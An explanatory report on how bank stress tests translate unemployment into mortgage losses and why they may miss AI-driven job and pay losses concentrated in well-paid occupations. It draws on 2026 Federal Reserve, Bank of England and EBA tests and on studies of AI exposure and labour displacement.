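# Stress testing banks for AI job losses concentrated in mortgage-heavy occupations

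## Mortgages, bank stress tests and the AI job-loss question

Bank supervisors regularly estimate how much banks would lose on their loans in a severe recession. For home loans, they rely heavily on the national unemployment rate and house prices. That method could work poorly for job losses caused by artificial intelligence. If AI systems take over much of the work of programmers or accountants, the number of lost jobs may look modest while the people who lose them owe a great deal on their homes, and the national unemployment rate counts every lost job the same. No country has yet seen AI job losses on that scale, and the problem is how to estimate in advance what banks would lose if one did.

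Two hypothetical economies start out identical, each with one million workers and $75 billion of mortgage debt spread over 300,000 loans. In each, 30,000 people lose their jobs, so unemployment rises by three percentage points. In the first economy, they are all renters in low-paid work, such as kitchen and warehouse staff, with no mortgage debt. In the second, they are all professionals who each owe $400,000 on a home. Together the professionals owe $12 billion, or 16% of the country's mortgage debt.

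Renters who lose their jobs fall behind on car loans and credit cards, and some stop paying landlords who have mortgages of their own. Professionals who lose their jobs may be able to keep paying their mortgages from savings or a partner's income. These effects narrow the gap in bank losses between layoffs among renters and layoffs among professionals. But a model that predicts mortgage losses from the rise in unemployment alone will produce the same estimate whichever group is laid off, and that estimate will be wrong for at least one of them.

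### From a missed payment to a bank loss

A mortgage is a loan secured on a home. If the borrower stops paying, the lender may foreclose, which means taking the home and selling it. A household might earn $120,000 a year and owe $360,000 on a home worth $450,000. If its main earner loses a job and the payments stop, the bank will usually try to make a deal first, perhaps by deferring some payments or extending the loan over more years. Lenders commonly treat a loan as in default once the borrower is about three months behind. If no deal holds, the bank forecloses.

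Whether the bank then loses money depends on the sale price. Suppose legal fees, unpaid taxes and selling costs come to 10% of that price. If the home still sells for $450,000, the sale leaves $405,000 after costs, which covers everything the household owes. In that market, the household would probably have sold the home itself and avoided the default. If prices have dropped and the home sells for only $340,000, the sale leaves $306,000 and the bank loses $54,000.

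Risk managers break this down into three quantities. The probability of default (PD) is the chance that a borrower defaults within a set period, usually one year. Loss given default (LGD) is the share of the outstanding loan that the lender loses after a default; in the bad sale it is $54,000 out of $360,000, or 15%. Exposure at default (EAD) is the amount owed when the borrower defaults, here $360,000. The expected loss is their product:

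Expected loss = PD × LGD × EAD

With a PD of 1%, the average expected loss per loan is 0.01 × 0.15 × $360,000 = $540. A bank with 1,000 such loans expects ten defaults that cost $54,000 each, or $540,000 in all. In a recession, PD and LGD tend to rise together, because the slump that puts people out of work also lowers house prices. Their increases multiply, so if PD rises fourfold to 4% and LGD doubles to 30%, the bank's expected loss rises eightfold to $4.32 million.

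An average PD can understate losses when AI hits occupations whose workers have large mortgages. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 borrowers work in such an occupation and owe $600,000 each, while the other 900 owe about $333,000 each. Total debt is still $360 million. If PD rises to 20% for the 100 and stays at 1% for everyone else, the bank should expect 20 defaults in the first group and nine in the second, an average PD of 2.9%. With LGD back at 15%, using that average in the formula gives an expected loss of about $1.57 million. Calculated separately, the expected loss is 0.20 × 0.15 × $60 million = $1.8 million for the hit occupation and $0.45 million for the others, a total of $2.25 million. This is 44% more from the same loans and the same number of defaults, because the borrowers most likely to default also owe the most. If their homes were also in the same few cities and fell in price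 together, a higher LGD for that group would widen the gap further.

Lenders use three ratios to judge how close a household is to trouble. The loan-to-value ratio (LTV) is the mortgage balance divided by the home's value, or 80% for the household above. The loan-to-income ratio (LTI) is the balance divided by the borrower's annual income, or 3 here. The debt-service ratio (DSR) is the share of household income spent on debt payments. On a new 30-year loan at 6.5% interest, the household would pay about $27,300 a year, a DSR of 23% if it has no other debts.

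A pay cut and a fall in house prices change different ratios. If the household's income halves, its LTI doubles to 6 and its DSR to about 46%, while its LTV stays at 80%. If the home's price falls to $340,000 instead, the LTV rises to 106% and the other two ratios stay the same. Roughly, an income shock raises PD and a price shock raises LGD, though economists disagree about how much owing more than the home is worth also pushes people into default.

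These numbers currently look comfortable for the United States. In *Nervous Lenders Are Safe Lenders*, Furman (2026) put debt payments at about 11% of household income, compared with 16% at the worst point of 2007–10, and household debt at 66% of GDP, compared with a peak of 98%. Both figures are averages over all households, including those with no debt, so they cannot show how stretched a programmer with a large new mortgage would be after a pay cut.

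### Capital and stress tests

A bank funds most of its lending with deposits and other borrowing, which it has to repay in full. The rest is its capital, which comes from the shares its owners bought and the profits they left in the business. Loan losses reduce the year's earnings first, then capital. Once the capital is gone, the bank can no longer repay everyone it owes.

Regulators therefore require a minimum amount of capital, and more of it for riskier loans. A loan's risk weight is the percentage of it that counts toward the requirement. At a risk weight of 50%, the $360 million in the 1,000 mortgages above counts as $180 million of risk-weighted assets. Another $120 million of business loans at a weight of 100% brings the bank's total to $300 million. The CET1 (common equity tier 1) ratio is a bank's highest-quality capital, mainly ordinary shares and retained profits, divided by its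 risk-weighted assets. With $36 million of such capital, this bank has a ratio of 12%. The recession loss of $4.32 million, with no earnings to absorb it, would reduce the ratio to about 10.6%. Regulators let banks hold less capital against each dollar of mortgages on the reasoning that mortgages rarely default, and a shock to borrowers who looked safe would call that reasoning into question.

In a stress test, supervisors or the banks themselves calculate banks' losses and remaining capital under a severe scenario, which is an assumed path for the economy over the next two or three years. Models project each bank's loan losses and revenue on that path, and from these its capital ratio in each quarter.

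Banks ran stress tests on themselves long before supervisors began running them publicly in 2009. At the time, investors could not tell which large American banks were solvent, so they hesitated to lend to any of them. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, worked with other agencies to test the 19 largest banks against one common scenario. They published each bank's results and told ten of the banks to raise about $75 billion in total. Confidence then began to return. Congress wrote regular stress tests into the Dodd-Frank Act the following year, and European and British supervisors built up their own programmes.

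The Federal Reserve (2026) says its stress tests aim to ensure that large banks can keep lending to households and businesses through a severe recession. It ordinarily uses the results to set part of each large bank's capital requirement, but its board has voted to freeze those requirements until 2027, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026). The journal also reports the Federal Reserve's warning that its scenarios are not forecasts. Supervisors can also run an exploratory scenario, a stress test that helps them learn about a risk but does not automatically affect required capital.

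The Federal Reserve's 2026 stress test covered 32 banks, which began with $12.6 trillion of risk-weighted assets and a combined CET1 ratio of 12.8%. *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* projects that in a simulated recession this ratio would fall to a low of 11.2% and recover to 12.7% by the end of nine quarters. The banks would lose 17.1% of their credit-card balances and 1.5% of their first-lien mortgages, the ordinary home loans that have first claim on the house. The 1.5% figure is based on how mortgages have behaved in the past.

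The scenarios are broad. Orrick's *FDIC and OCC release 2026 stress test scenarios* (2026), a law firm's summary of two other US bank regulators' versions, counts 28 variables in the FDIC's severe case, including GDP, unemployment, share prices and interest rates. Unemployment is a national rate, so regulators don't have to specify which workers lose their jobs.

### Where the AI question came from

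Most people who worry about AI and mortgages first came across the idea in a piece of fiction. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), posted on 22 February by Citrini Research, a New York investment research firm, is written as a memo dated 30 June 2028 that looks back on a slump. Citrini labelled it "a scenario, not a prediction". In it, companies replace office staff with AI and spend the savings on more AI, while laid-off workers cut their own spending. US unemployment reaches 10.2% and the S&P 500 falls 38% from its peak. One product manager who earned $180,000 a year ends up driving for Uber on $45,000.

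The memo then covers the American mortgage market, which Citrini put at about $13 trillion. Lenders write thirty-year loans assuming that the borrower's income will stay roughly the same. If a whole class of borrowers can no longer earn that income, Citrini asked, "are prime mortgages money good?" Prime borrowers are those with strong credit records, and "money good" is traders' slang for certain to be repaid. The borrowers in the story have credit scores of 780, out of a maximum of 850, and made down payments of 20%. Many loans in 2008 were unsound from the start, but in this story, Citrini wrote, "the loans were good on day one", and the borrowers' prospects changed afterwards.

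At first, the fictional households keep up their mortgage payments by drawing on retirement accounts and running up credit card debt, which hides their trouble. Then missed payments jump in San Francisco, Seattle, Manhattan and Austin while the national average stays within its normal range, which is another form of the two-economies problem. Even in the story, missed payments stay well below 2008 levels, and the mortgage crash is something the narrator fears will come later in the year.

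None of this is an estimate. Citrini supplied no PD or LGD for the mortgages, and it invented the headlines about falling home prices along with everything else set after February 2026. The memo also distinguishes the AI shock from earlier local slumps, such as the one in Texas when oil collapsed in the 1980s. The two arguably seem more alike than the memo suggests, since loans in Texas also went bad because the industry that paid the borrowers had shrunk. Citrini did put a clear question about the income behind prime loans to a very large audience.

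That audience was already nervous. Earlier in the month, the AI executive Matt Shumer had told white-collar workers to be afraid in an essay that drew 85 million views on X (Fortune, 2026). On the Monday after Citrini's post, the Dow Jones index fell 822 points. Kanchwala's *AI Set To Devastate White-Collar Jobs & Spark Economic Spiral* (2026) attributed the drop to the post. Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) said only that the week's dip might have been "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". By Thursday, the trading firm Citadel Securities had published a rebuttal (Lichtenberg, 2026).

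Within days, US News published an article, also carried by WTOP, on what would happen to white-collar workers' mortgages. The people it quoted disagreed about nearly every step. A real estate broker near Seattle thought companies were using AI as "a scapegoat" for layoffs they wanted anyway. A housing economist expected people to miss credit card and car loan payments before mortgage payments, so any effect on housing would come late. A bank executive in charge of defaults said lenders had learned in 2008 and 2020 how to keep struggling borrowers out of foreclosure. These are opinions, and nobody in the article offered numbers, but each points to a step in Citrini's story that could be wrong.

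Officials were considering AI's effect on jobs before the memo appeared. In a speech on 17 February, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr described three scenarios for AI and work, one of which left a large population of "unemployable" workers (Gioino, 2026, *Fed governor lays out 3 AI scenarios*). A week later, his colleague Lisa Cook warned that the Fed might be unable to counter unemployment caused by AI, since the economy could be growing strongly at the same time (Curran, 2026, *Cook Says Fed May Not Be Able to Counter AI-Driven Job Loss*). On 5 March, *Bank of England to Scenario Plan an AI Shock* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reported that the Bank would model such a shock and consider adding the resulting loan defaults to its stress tests. By October, AI was one option for the Bank's next exploratory exercise, but nothing had been decided (Claims Journal, 2026, *Bank of England Considers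 Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector*).

At the annual central bankers' meeting in Jackson Hole, the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier urged bank regulators to get ahead of the risks from AI (Crosman, 2026, *5 dystopian AI futures bankers heard about at Jackson Hole*). In a speech in late September, Barr said that AI had not yet had a material effect on the labour market, but that governments and businesses should get ready (Campbell, 2026, *Barr: 'now is the time' to prepare for AI-driven job losses*).

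Between an AI system that can do an accountant's work and a bank that runs short of capital lies a chain of events, and a weak link anywhere limits the damage further along. In order, the links are:

1. The occupation shock. Employers cut jobs or pay in particular occupations. In a stress scenario, the assumed cut is the displacement shock.
2. Household income. Severance pay, benefits, a partner's earnings or a new job may make up some of what the worker has lost.
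3. Default. Some of the households that are still short miss payments for long enough that the lender counts the loan as in default.
4. Bank capital. Defaults become losses, to a degree that depends on what the homes sell for, and the losses reduce the CET1 ratio once they exceed the bank's earnings.
5. Second-round effects. Forced sales and lower spending push down house prices and cost other people their jobs, and weakened banks lend less, all of which leads to further defaults.
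6. The response. Supervisors may ask banks for more capital or better data, and governments and lenders may help borrowers to keep paying.

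## How supervisors now turn unemployment into mortgage losses

In October 2025 the Federal Reserve published detailed documentation of its stress test models and invited public comment. Anyone can now trace how a rise in unemployment affects a bank's capital requirement. The calculation does not use the borrower's occupation, although it could at several points.

### Inside the Federal Reserve's test

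Supervisors start with a scenario. In the 2026 scenario, the ABA Banking Journal reported, unemployment peaks at 10%, house prices fall 30% and commercial property prices fall 39%. Unemployment starts at about 4.5%, so it rises roughly 5.5 percentage points. The Federal Reserve's *Macroeconomic Model Guide* (2025) documents the model behind these national paths.

Next, the Fed converts the national paths into local ones, because its mortgage model runs on state and county figures. In 2025 it used regressions on past data, so house prices fell further in states where they had historically swung more than the national average. In its *Proposed Model Changes for 2026 Stress Test* (2025), the Fed proposed giving every region the same change instead. Suppose unemployment starts at 3% in one state and 6% in another. If it rose 5.5 points nationally and house prices fell 30%, unemployment would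 peak at 8.5% in the first state and 11.5% in the second, and house prices would fall 30% in both.

The Fed argued that the places a recession hurts most vary with its cause, so past recessions are a poor guide to where the next one will hit. That is a fair point, and it applies to AI, since job losses among programmers and accountants could fall hardest on cities that came through 2008 fairly well. Assuming the same rise in unemployment everywhere makes banks easier to compare, but it also rules out any scenario in which unemployment rises more in San Francisco than in Cleveland.

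The third input is data on the loans. Banks report each mortgage to the Fed individually, with its balance, interest rate, location and loan-to-value ratio, and the borrower's credit score. Lenders ask mortgage applicants for their employer and job title, but the Fed's reporting form has no field for either.

The Fed uses an expected-loss approach for first-lien mortgages, according to its *Overview of Modeling Framework*. It multiplies the probability of default, the loss given default and the exposure at default. The probability of default depends on features of the loan and the borrower, such as the loan-to-value ratio and credit score, and on economic conditions, including unemployment and house prices. The Fed estimates the strength of each effect from data on past loans.

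To predict loss given default (LGD), the 2025 model first estimated how long each loan would take to get from default to the sale of the home, partly from the change in the state's unemployment rate. It then used that delay, with other details of the loan, the borrower and the economy, to predict the loss. The Federal Reserve proposed replacing the predicted delay with one figure for all loans, the 75th percentile of delays for sales that lenders completed between 2005 and 2019. It left out the pandemic, when payment holidays and foreclosure bans lengthened the delays, because it thought a repeat unlikely.

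Finally, the Fed uses each bank's projected CET1 ratio to set its stress capital buffer. The buffer equals the largest fall in the ratio over the nine quarters, plus four quarters of planned dividends as a share of risk-weighted assets, with a floor of 2.5%. Banks hold it on top of a 4.5% minimum, and a bank whose ratio falls into the buffer faces limits on dividends and bonuses. Capital One's ratio fell from 14.3% to 11.0% in the 2026 test, which would mean a buffer of 3.3% plus dividends.

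This year's results will not change any bank's buffer because of the freeze on capital requirements. The Federal Reserve wants to correct its models based on public comments before it calculates new buffers. It has also proposed averaging two years of results when it sets buffers, according to S&P Global (2026). A harsh result in a single year would then move a bank's buffer only half as far.

Governor Michael Barr voted against the freeze. According to *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*, a news summary of the decision, he said the Fed was holding buffers at outdated levels and had made the test less severe by changing its models. The projected fall in the banks' combined CET1 ratio has shrunk, from 2.8 points in 2024 to 1.8 in 2025 and 1.6 in 2026. In the Federal Reserve's *Accessibility Tables*, which break down the latest change, loan losses made the 2026 result slightly worse, but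 higher interest income more than offset this. Model changes could still explain some of that income, since the Fed had also proposed changes to its revenue models.

### Mortgages in the 2026 results

The 32 banks in the 2026 test lost $708 billion in the simulated recession. Loans accounted for $625 billion of the losses, and trading, securities and other items accounted for the rest. The banks also earned $719 billion before loan losses, and they ended the nine quarters with a combined pre-tax profit of $1.2 billion.

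Losses on first-lien mortgages were $22.5 billion, or 3% of the total. Home equity loans and other second mortgages added $5.5 billion. Credit cards lost $203 billion and business loans $158 billion. Doubling the first-lien losses would have added about as much to total losses as an 11% increase in card losses.

At a loss rate of 1.5%, the $22.5 billion in losses implies that these banks hold about $1.5 trillion of first-lien mortgages, a small part of the roughly $13 trillion market. The losses equal 0.18% of the banks' $12.6 trillion of risk-weighted assets, so doubling them would lower the combined CET1 ratio by about another 0.18 percentage points before tax. On these figures, an AI shock that hurt only mortgages would have to be many times worse than the recession in the Fed's scenario to threaten the big American banks as a group.

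Among banks with mortgages, the Federal Reserve projected first-lien mortgage loss rates ranging from 0.9% at Wells Fargo and Ally to 2.8% at the US arm of Royal Bank of Canada. These differences reflect the loan features that banks report, which do not include borrowers' occupations.

### Where occupation drops out

Suppose a nurse and a translator live in the same county, and each has a credit score of 760 and owes $400,000 on a home worth $500,000. If their loans are otherwise alike, the Fed's model gives them the same probability of default in every quarter of every scenario. If AI then eliminated half the translation jobs in the country, the translator would be far more likely to default than the nurse. But the Fed could enter the shock only as a small rise in national unemployment, which would raise both probabilities by the same small amount.

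Fixing this would require an occupation field on the reporting form, separate unemployment paths for translators and nurses in the scenario, and an estimate in the PD equation of how each group's job losses affect its defaults.

The existing estimate of how unemployment affects defaults also reflects who lost their jobs in past recessions and what help they received. For credit cards, the relationship broke down in 2020 and 2021, when unemployment soared but government support kept many cardholders from defaulting. The Federal Reserve proposed adding a special variable for those years to the 2026 model, because otherwise the model would have become much less sensitive to unemployment. An AI shock could cause more defaults than the existing estimate implies, if the people who lost their jobs owed more than the unemployed did in earlier recessions.

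### The British and European tests

The Bank of England and the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU's banking regulator, leave the modelling to the banks. In the Bank of England's 2025 Bank Capital Stress Test, seven large lenders projected their own losses in a common scenario, and Bank staff then challenged the results. In the scenario, the economy shrank by 5% and unemployment roughly doubled, as the BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk* reported. House prices fell 28%.

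The Bank's scenario also raised its policy interest rate to 8%. Most British borrowers fix their mortgage rate for only a few years, so a large share would have had to refinance at much higher rates during the stress. A household could struggle to pay even with both earners still in work, so the British test has a second source of mortgage defaults besides job loss. This source does not distinguish between occupations any better than unemployment does. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) includes projected impairments, the charges that banks take for expected loan losses, for each lender.

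The EBA's 2025 stress test covered 64 banks over three years. Each country had its own path for unemployment and house prices, and the banks ran their own models under common rules. In the scenario, EU GDP fell by 6.3%, unemployment rose to about 12% and house prices fell by about 16%.

| | Federal Reserve, 2026 | Bank of England, 2025 | EBA, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks tested | 32 | 7 | 64 |
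| Who models the losses | The Fed | The banks | The banks |
| Peak unemployment | 10% | 8.5% | About 12% |
| Fall in house prices | 30% | 28% | About 16% |
| Fall in combined CET1 ratio | 1.6 points | 3.5 points | 3.7 points |
| Detail on unemployment | National path, adapted to states and counties | One path for the UK | One path per country |

The three falls in capital are not directly comparable, since the tests have different rules about income and run for different periods. All three treat unemployment in much the same way.

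The EBA's scenario includes separate output paths for different industries, so a bank can project heavier losses on business loans to chemical plants than on loans to supermarkets. The scenario has no equivalent for households, so projected losses on a chemical worker's mortgage depend on the national unemployment rate, even when the chemical industry does much worse than the rest of the economy. British and European banks could in principle match mortgages to the jobs borrowers listed on their applications, but the official scenarios don't project job losses by occupation.

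### Does a severe recession already cover an AI shock?

Supervisors can reasonably argue that a stress test does not need to predict the right scenario if it is harsh enough. A bank that can survive 10% unemployment and a 30% fall in house prices can probably survive many shocks that supervisors did not anticipate.

The reply is mostly right about severity. The household in the opening section owed $360,000 on a $450,000 home. After selling costs, the bank loses nothing on that loan unless the home's value falls by more than 11%. The LGD is about 4% if the price falls 15%, and about 21%, nearly five times as much, if it falls 30% as in the Fed's scenario.

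In the opening example of the professionals, the 3% of workers who lost their jobs owed 16% of all mortgage debt. The Fed's 5.5-point rise in unemployment would reach 5.5% of mortgage debt if it were spread evenly across that debt, about a third as much. But bank losses in the professionals' economy would still be about 40% smaller than in the Fed's recession if house prices there fell 15%, the same share of people in each group defaulted, and all of them had loans like the household's. For a concentrated shock to cause larger losses than the Fed's recession, house prices would also have to fall a lot.

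The Fed's scenario tests every bank against the same recession, so even a severe scenario does not capture how job losses are distributed, and a bank with mortgages concentrated in one vulnerable city gets no special scrutiny. First Citizens, which took over the loans of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, had the lowest projected CET1 ratio of the 32 banks, at 6.7%. Its projected first-lien loss rate was 1.8%, the same as at M&T, which is based in Buffalo. First Citizens may well have lent to more software engineers than M&T did, but the model would not raise its projected losses for that reason. The people most exposed to an AI shock may also have excellent credit scores, which lower their probability of default in the model.

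The timing of losses is harder to judge. In the 2026 test, the combined CET1 ratio reached its low in the fourth quarter and had nearly recovered by the ninth, but defaults after an AI shock could come later. Suppose an accountant loses a job one year into the scenario, keeps paying the mortgage for 15 months from severance pay and savings, and then defaults after three months of missed payments. The default comes in month 30, but the test ends at month 27. The accountant may also find work at half the old salary and no longer count as unemployed, but the mortgage would still be hard to pay.

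But banks can absorb slow losses more easily than sudden ones. In the Fed's recession scenario, the 32 banks earn about $80 billion a quarter before loan losses, several times their mortgage losses for the whole nine quarters. A bank with steady earnings could absorb years of extra defaults, so long as its depositors and investors did not lose confidence first. Lower pay is a more serious problem for the test than late default. A permanent pay cut in one occupation could cause defaults with almost no rise in unemployment, and a general recession scenario would represent that poorly.

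### What authorities have done about AI

The Bank of England has gone furthest in putting AI into a scenario, but it chose a fall in share prices as the shock. In its July *Financial Stability Report* (2026), investors lose faith in the productivity and profits expected from AI. US shares fall 45% over six quarters, and the extra interest that companies pay to borrow rises by 3.5 percentage points. UK GDP falls by 2.2 points, with about half of that coming from the higher borrowing costs and over a third from the fall in shares.

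The Bank concluded that its 2024 and 2025 bank tests already covered the economic effects of such a crash. This seems right for a crash in share prices, which would affect British households mainly through a general slowdown milder than the 5% contraction banks had already withstood in testing. The conclusion is much weaker for job losses concentrated in particular occupations, because comparing GDP figures doesn't show which borrowers are out of work.

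The Bank's scenario is also nearly the opposite of the one that worries people about mortgages, in which programmers and accountants lose their jobs because AI works well. In the Bank's scenario, share prices crash because AI earns less than investors hoped. Both could happen in turn, or even together if AI replaced workers without making its developers much money, but the Bank modelled only the case where AI disappoints investors.

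The Bank did list labour market developments among the trends it would monitor to judge how AI might affect the financial system. It also told financial firms to keep up with new correlations in their lending that their stress tests might miss. It judged that household borrowers as a whole were resilient and that some vulnerable, low-income households were the most exposed. An AI shock to well-paid office work would first affect better-paid borrowers instead.

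*BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (Dow Jones, 2026) reports that in November the Bank warned about the debts of the big technology companies building data centres, whose borrowing and other commitments now exceed $4 trillion. The article also covers cyber attacks but does not mention job losses. The Bank will add advanced AI to its 2027 operational resilience test, but *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the test will examine how financial firms would cope with cyber incidents and disrupted services. Passing it would not show how many of a bank's mortgages are to people whose jobs AI may soon replace.

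In October, the Claims Journal reported that the Bank might run an exercise on AI's wider economic effects. The Bank's current system-wide exploratory scenario is about private markets, and traces how stress spreads between banks, investment funds and other firms.

The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* of November 2026 included a special feature on AI's effects on the real economy. Elsewhere in the review, the bank warned that weaker demand for workers, alongside higher energy costs, could strain vulnerable households. The main AI concerns in the foreword were cyber threats, high share valuations and the growing debts of AI firms.

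Most of the Federal Reserve's public discussion of AI and jobs has come from Barr. On 12 November, six weeks after the speech urging governments and businesses to prepare, Barr warned of "serious short-term disruptions" to jobs, without predicting them (Reuters, *Fed's Barr*, 2026). Barr said there had been "relatively little displacement" so far, with some signs that AI was replacing younger and less experienced workers. Four days later, Barr gave a speech on AI and financial stability. The Fed's chairman, Kevin Warsh, has also appointed a task force on what AI may mean for the economy.

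None of this has yet become a stress test of job losses by occupation. According to *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*, one of Barr's fellow board members has urged the Fed to cover a wider range of shocks with exploratory scenarios, which could include one on AI. That scenario might need to look very different from a normal recession. Lichtenberg reported that Barr's February scenario of widespread unemployability was a "jobless boom", so output might keep growing while unemployment rose. In the Fed, Bank of England and EBA scenarios, output falls as unemployment rises.

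## From AI exposure to job and pay losses by occupation

A stress test by occupation requires an estimate of the share of pay each occupation would lose. None of the official scenarios contains this figure, but a supervisor could calculate it by multiplying four fractions.

Occupation income loss = exposure × adoption × share of affected work cut × (1 − share of income recovered)

Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up. Adoption is the share of that work for which people use AI. Multiplying the two gives the share of the occupation's work done with AI. The third term is how much of that work employers stop paying people to do. The last term accounts for what the affected workers earn in new jobs. A model should add severance, benefits and a partner's pay only at the household level, to avoid counting them twice.

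If AI could help with half of an occupation's tasks, people used it for 40% of that work, and employers cut half of the work done with AI, the occupation would lose 10% of its jobs. If the displaced workers then earned 75% of their old pay elsewhere, the total pay of everyone originally in the occupation would fall by 2.5%. Economists have decent evidence on exposure and on how much of their old pay laid-off workers recover. They know less about adoption, and very little about how much work employers will cut.

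### What AI could do

Most estimates of exposure start from O*NET, a US government database that breaks each occupation into tasks. For *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, had people and the company's GPT-4 model rate about 19,000 of these tasks. The raters judged whether a language model would at least halve the time a worker needs to do the task at the same quality, and whether a chatbot alone would be enough or someone would first have to build software around it.

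Researchers who use these ratings often give a chatbot-ready task full weight and a task that needs extra software half weight. If an occupation has ten equally important tasks, of which three are chatbot-ready and four need extra software, its score is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5.

Eloundou and colleagues found that workers could do about 15% of US work tasks much faster with a chatbot alone, and between 47% and 56% with software built on top of it. Better-paid occupations tended to score higher, which is why AI exposure is relevant to mortgage risk. A later study, *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026), uses the same ratings and lists exposure at 82% for interpreters and translators, 64% for web developers, 59% for secretaries and 50% for financial analysts.

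Eloundou and colleagues based their ratings on the models then available through ChatGPT, which did not yet include GPT-4, and on software that people might build around such models. AI agents now work on their own for hours at a time, so a score of 50% from 2023 may well be too low for 2026.

Another approach looks at what people already use AI for. Anthropic (2026), which makes the AI model Claude, publishes an Economic Index that sorts a sample of Claude sessions by the kind of work they involve. Its economists used this data to build a measure called observed exposure. It counts a task only if people use Claude for it at work in significant volume, and gives half weight where Claude assists the person instead of doing the task. Computer programmers score highest at 74.5%, followed by customer service representatives at 70.1% and data entry staff at 67.1%, according to The Decoder, a technology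 news site. Cooks and bartenders score near zero.

The two measures give very different levels of exposure. Observed exposure averages 14% across occupations, far below what the 2023 raters thought possible. Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 Claude users this spring, and their estimates of the share of their tasks that AI could do were above the observed figure for their occupations and below the 2023 ratings. The sample was not typical, since about 30% worked in computing or mathematics, against 4% of American workers. A supervisor could reasonably treat observed exposure as the low end for an occupation and the task ratings as the high end, though the high end may have risen since 2023.

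### How much people use it

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) offer the most usable numbers for the other terms. Their working paper, published by Anthropic's research institute in September, simulates the US economy to 2030 under modest, substantial and extreme change. They start adoption at 0.10, based on a Census Bureau survey of how many firms use AI, and set it at 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 in 2030. They label the 2030 values as assumptions and attach no probabilities to them.

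Even today's value is uncertain. Multiplying their current exposure of 0.14 by adoption of 0.10 implies that people do 1.4% of all work with AI, but surveys of American workers from late 2024 to mid-2026 put AI use at between 4.1% and 6.3% of work hours. The measures differ somewhat, because an hour spent with an AI assistant open isn't an hour of work the AI did. Still, the starting point could be off by a factor of three or four, so the possible values for 2030 span a wide range.

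### How much work employers cut

Suppose a firm has ten accountants who prepare 1,000 tax returns a year, and AI cuts the time each return takes by 20%. Each accountant can now do 125 returns instead of 100. If the firm still has 1,000 returns to do, it needs only eight accountants. If it lowers its prices and the work grows to 1,250 returns, it needs all ten. The accountants' exposure is the same in both cases. Eloundou and colleagues say explicitly that their scores do not separate work that AI speeds up from work that it takes away.

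How the exposure is spread across a job's tasks also matters. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, a study of American firms from 2010 to 2023, found that employers' demand for labour fell in tasks with more AI exposure. When only a few of a job's tasks were exposed, workers could shift their effort to the rest, which offset some of the loss. For example, an accountant who hands bookkeeping over to AI can spend more time advising clients, but would have less other work to move to if AI did part of every task.

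Anthropic is an extreme case of AI adoption. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, AI agents there were logging six hours of work for every hour employees worked. Output per person rose, and the company shifted its hiring away from junior technical staff. A fast-growing AI company is probably a poor guide to what an insurer or a bank would do with the same tools, but broader data also show higher output and fewer junior workers.

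In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The data covered between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month, and the study sorted occupations into five groups by their exposure rating. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. The exposed groups therefore had about 19% fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the others (89 rather than 110 for every 100 they had when ChatGPT was released).

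Older workers show no comparable gap. In the same exposed occupations, the number of employees aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10%. Few 22- to 25-year-olds have a mortgage, so the best-known evidence of AI's effect on jobs comes from a group with very little mortgage debt. Mortgage holders seem to have avoided this effect so far.

The 19% figure may also overstate AI's effect. The gap shrinks by about half when Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and had already begun to lose ground before ChatGPT was released. From 2022 to 2024, the gap was 13 percentage points in the payroll sample but only 2 points in a large Census Bureau survey, too small to distinguish from zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive, which seems right to me. Young people in these occupations have fared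 worse, and AI is one of several plausible causes.

Other studies have found similar patterns, but the cause is unclear. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes similar falls in the hiring of young people in exposed jobs in Britain. Employment of young workers also fell in Denmark, but the fall wasn't concentrated in workplaces that encouraged staff to use AI, which weakens the case that AI caused it. Anthropic's economists found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022. They did find a 14% drop in the rate at which young people started jobs in exposed occupations, though TechInformed reports that the result was barely statistically significant.

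*How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) shows why these findings offer only limited reassurance. American workers report that AI saves them between 1.4% and 2.2% of their hours. If employers turned every saved hour into job cuts, employment would fall by roughly that much, which is hard to detect in survey data. Meng and Chen's main estimate of the largest fall in employment the data still allow, per hour of work done with AI, is 0.39. Full conversion of saved time into job cuts would give 0.36, so the data cannot rule it out.

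Meng and Chen's ratio is close to the third term in the formula, since both measure how much employment falls for each unit of work that AI affects. Read that way, the data so far fit any value of the term from zero to about 0.4. This range depends on strong assumptions, including that employers in every occupation respond alike, and Meng and Chen chose several of their methods after seeing the results. A second version of their calculation gives an upper limit of 0.45.

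Korinek and colleagues assume that half of the work done with AI passes from people to machines in their modest scenario, three-quarters in the substantial one and nine-tenths in the extreme one. New tasks for people then replace half, a quarter and none of that loss, respectively, so the net loss is 0.25, 0.56 or 0.90 of the work done with AI. The modest value is well within Meng and Chen's range. The other two are well above it and assume that future AI will replace much more labour per hour of use than today's does.

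### Pay cuts and slower hiring

Employers can also reduce what they spend on an occupation by paying people less. In Korinek and colleagues' model, the faster wages fall, the fewer people employers lay off. In the extreme scenario, pay in office and professional work is 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI, and nearly one in five of those workers is unemployed.

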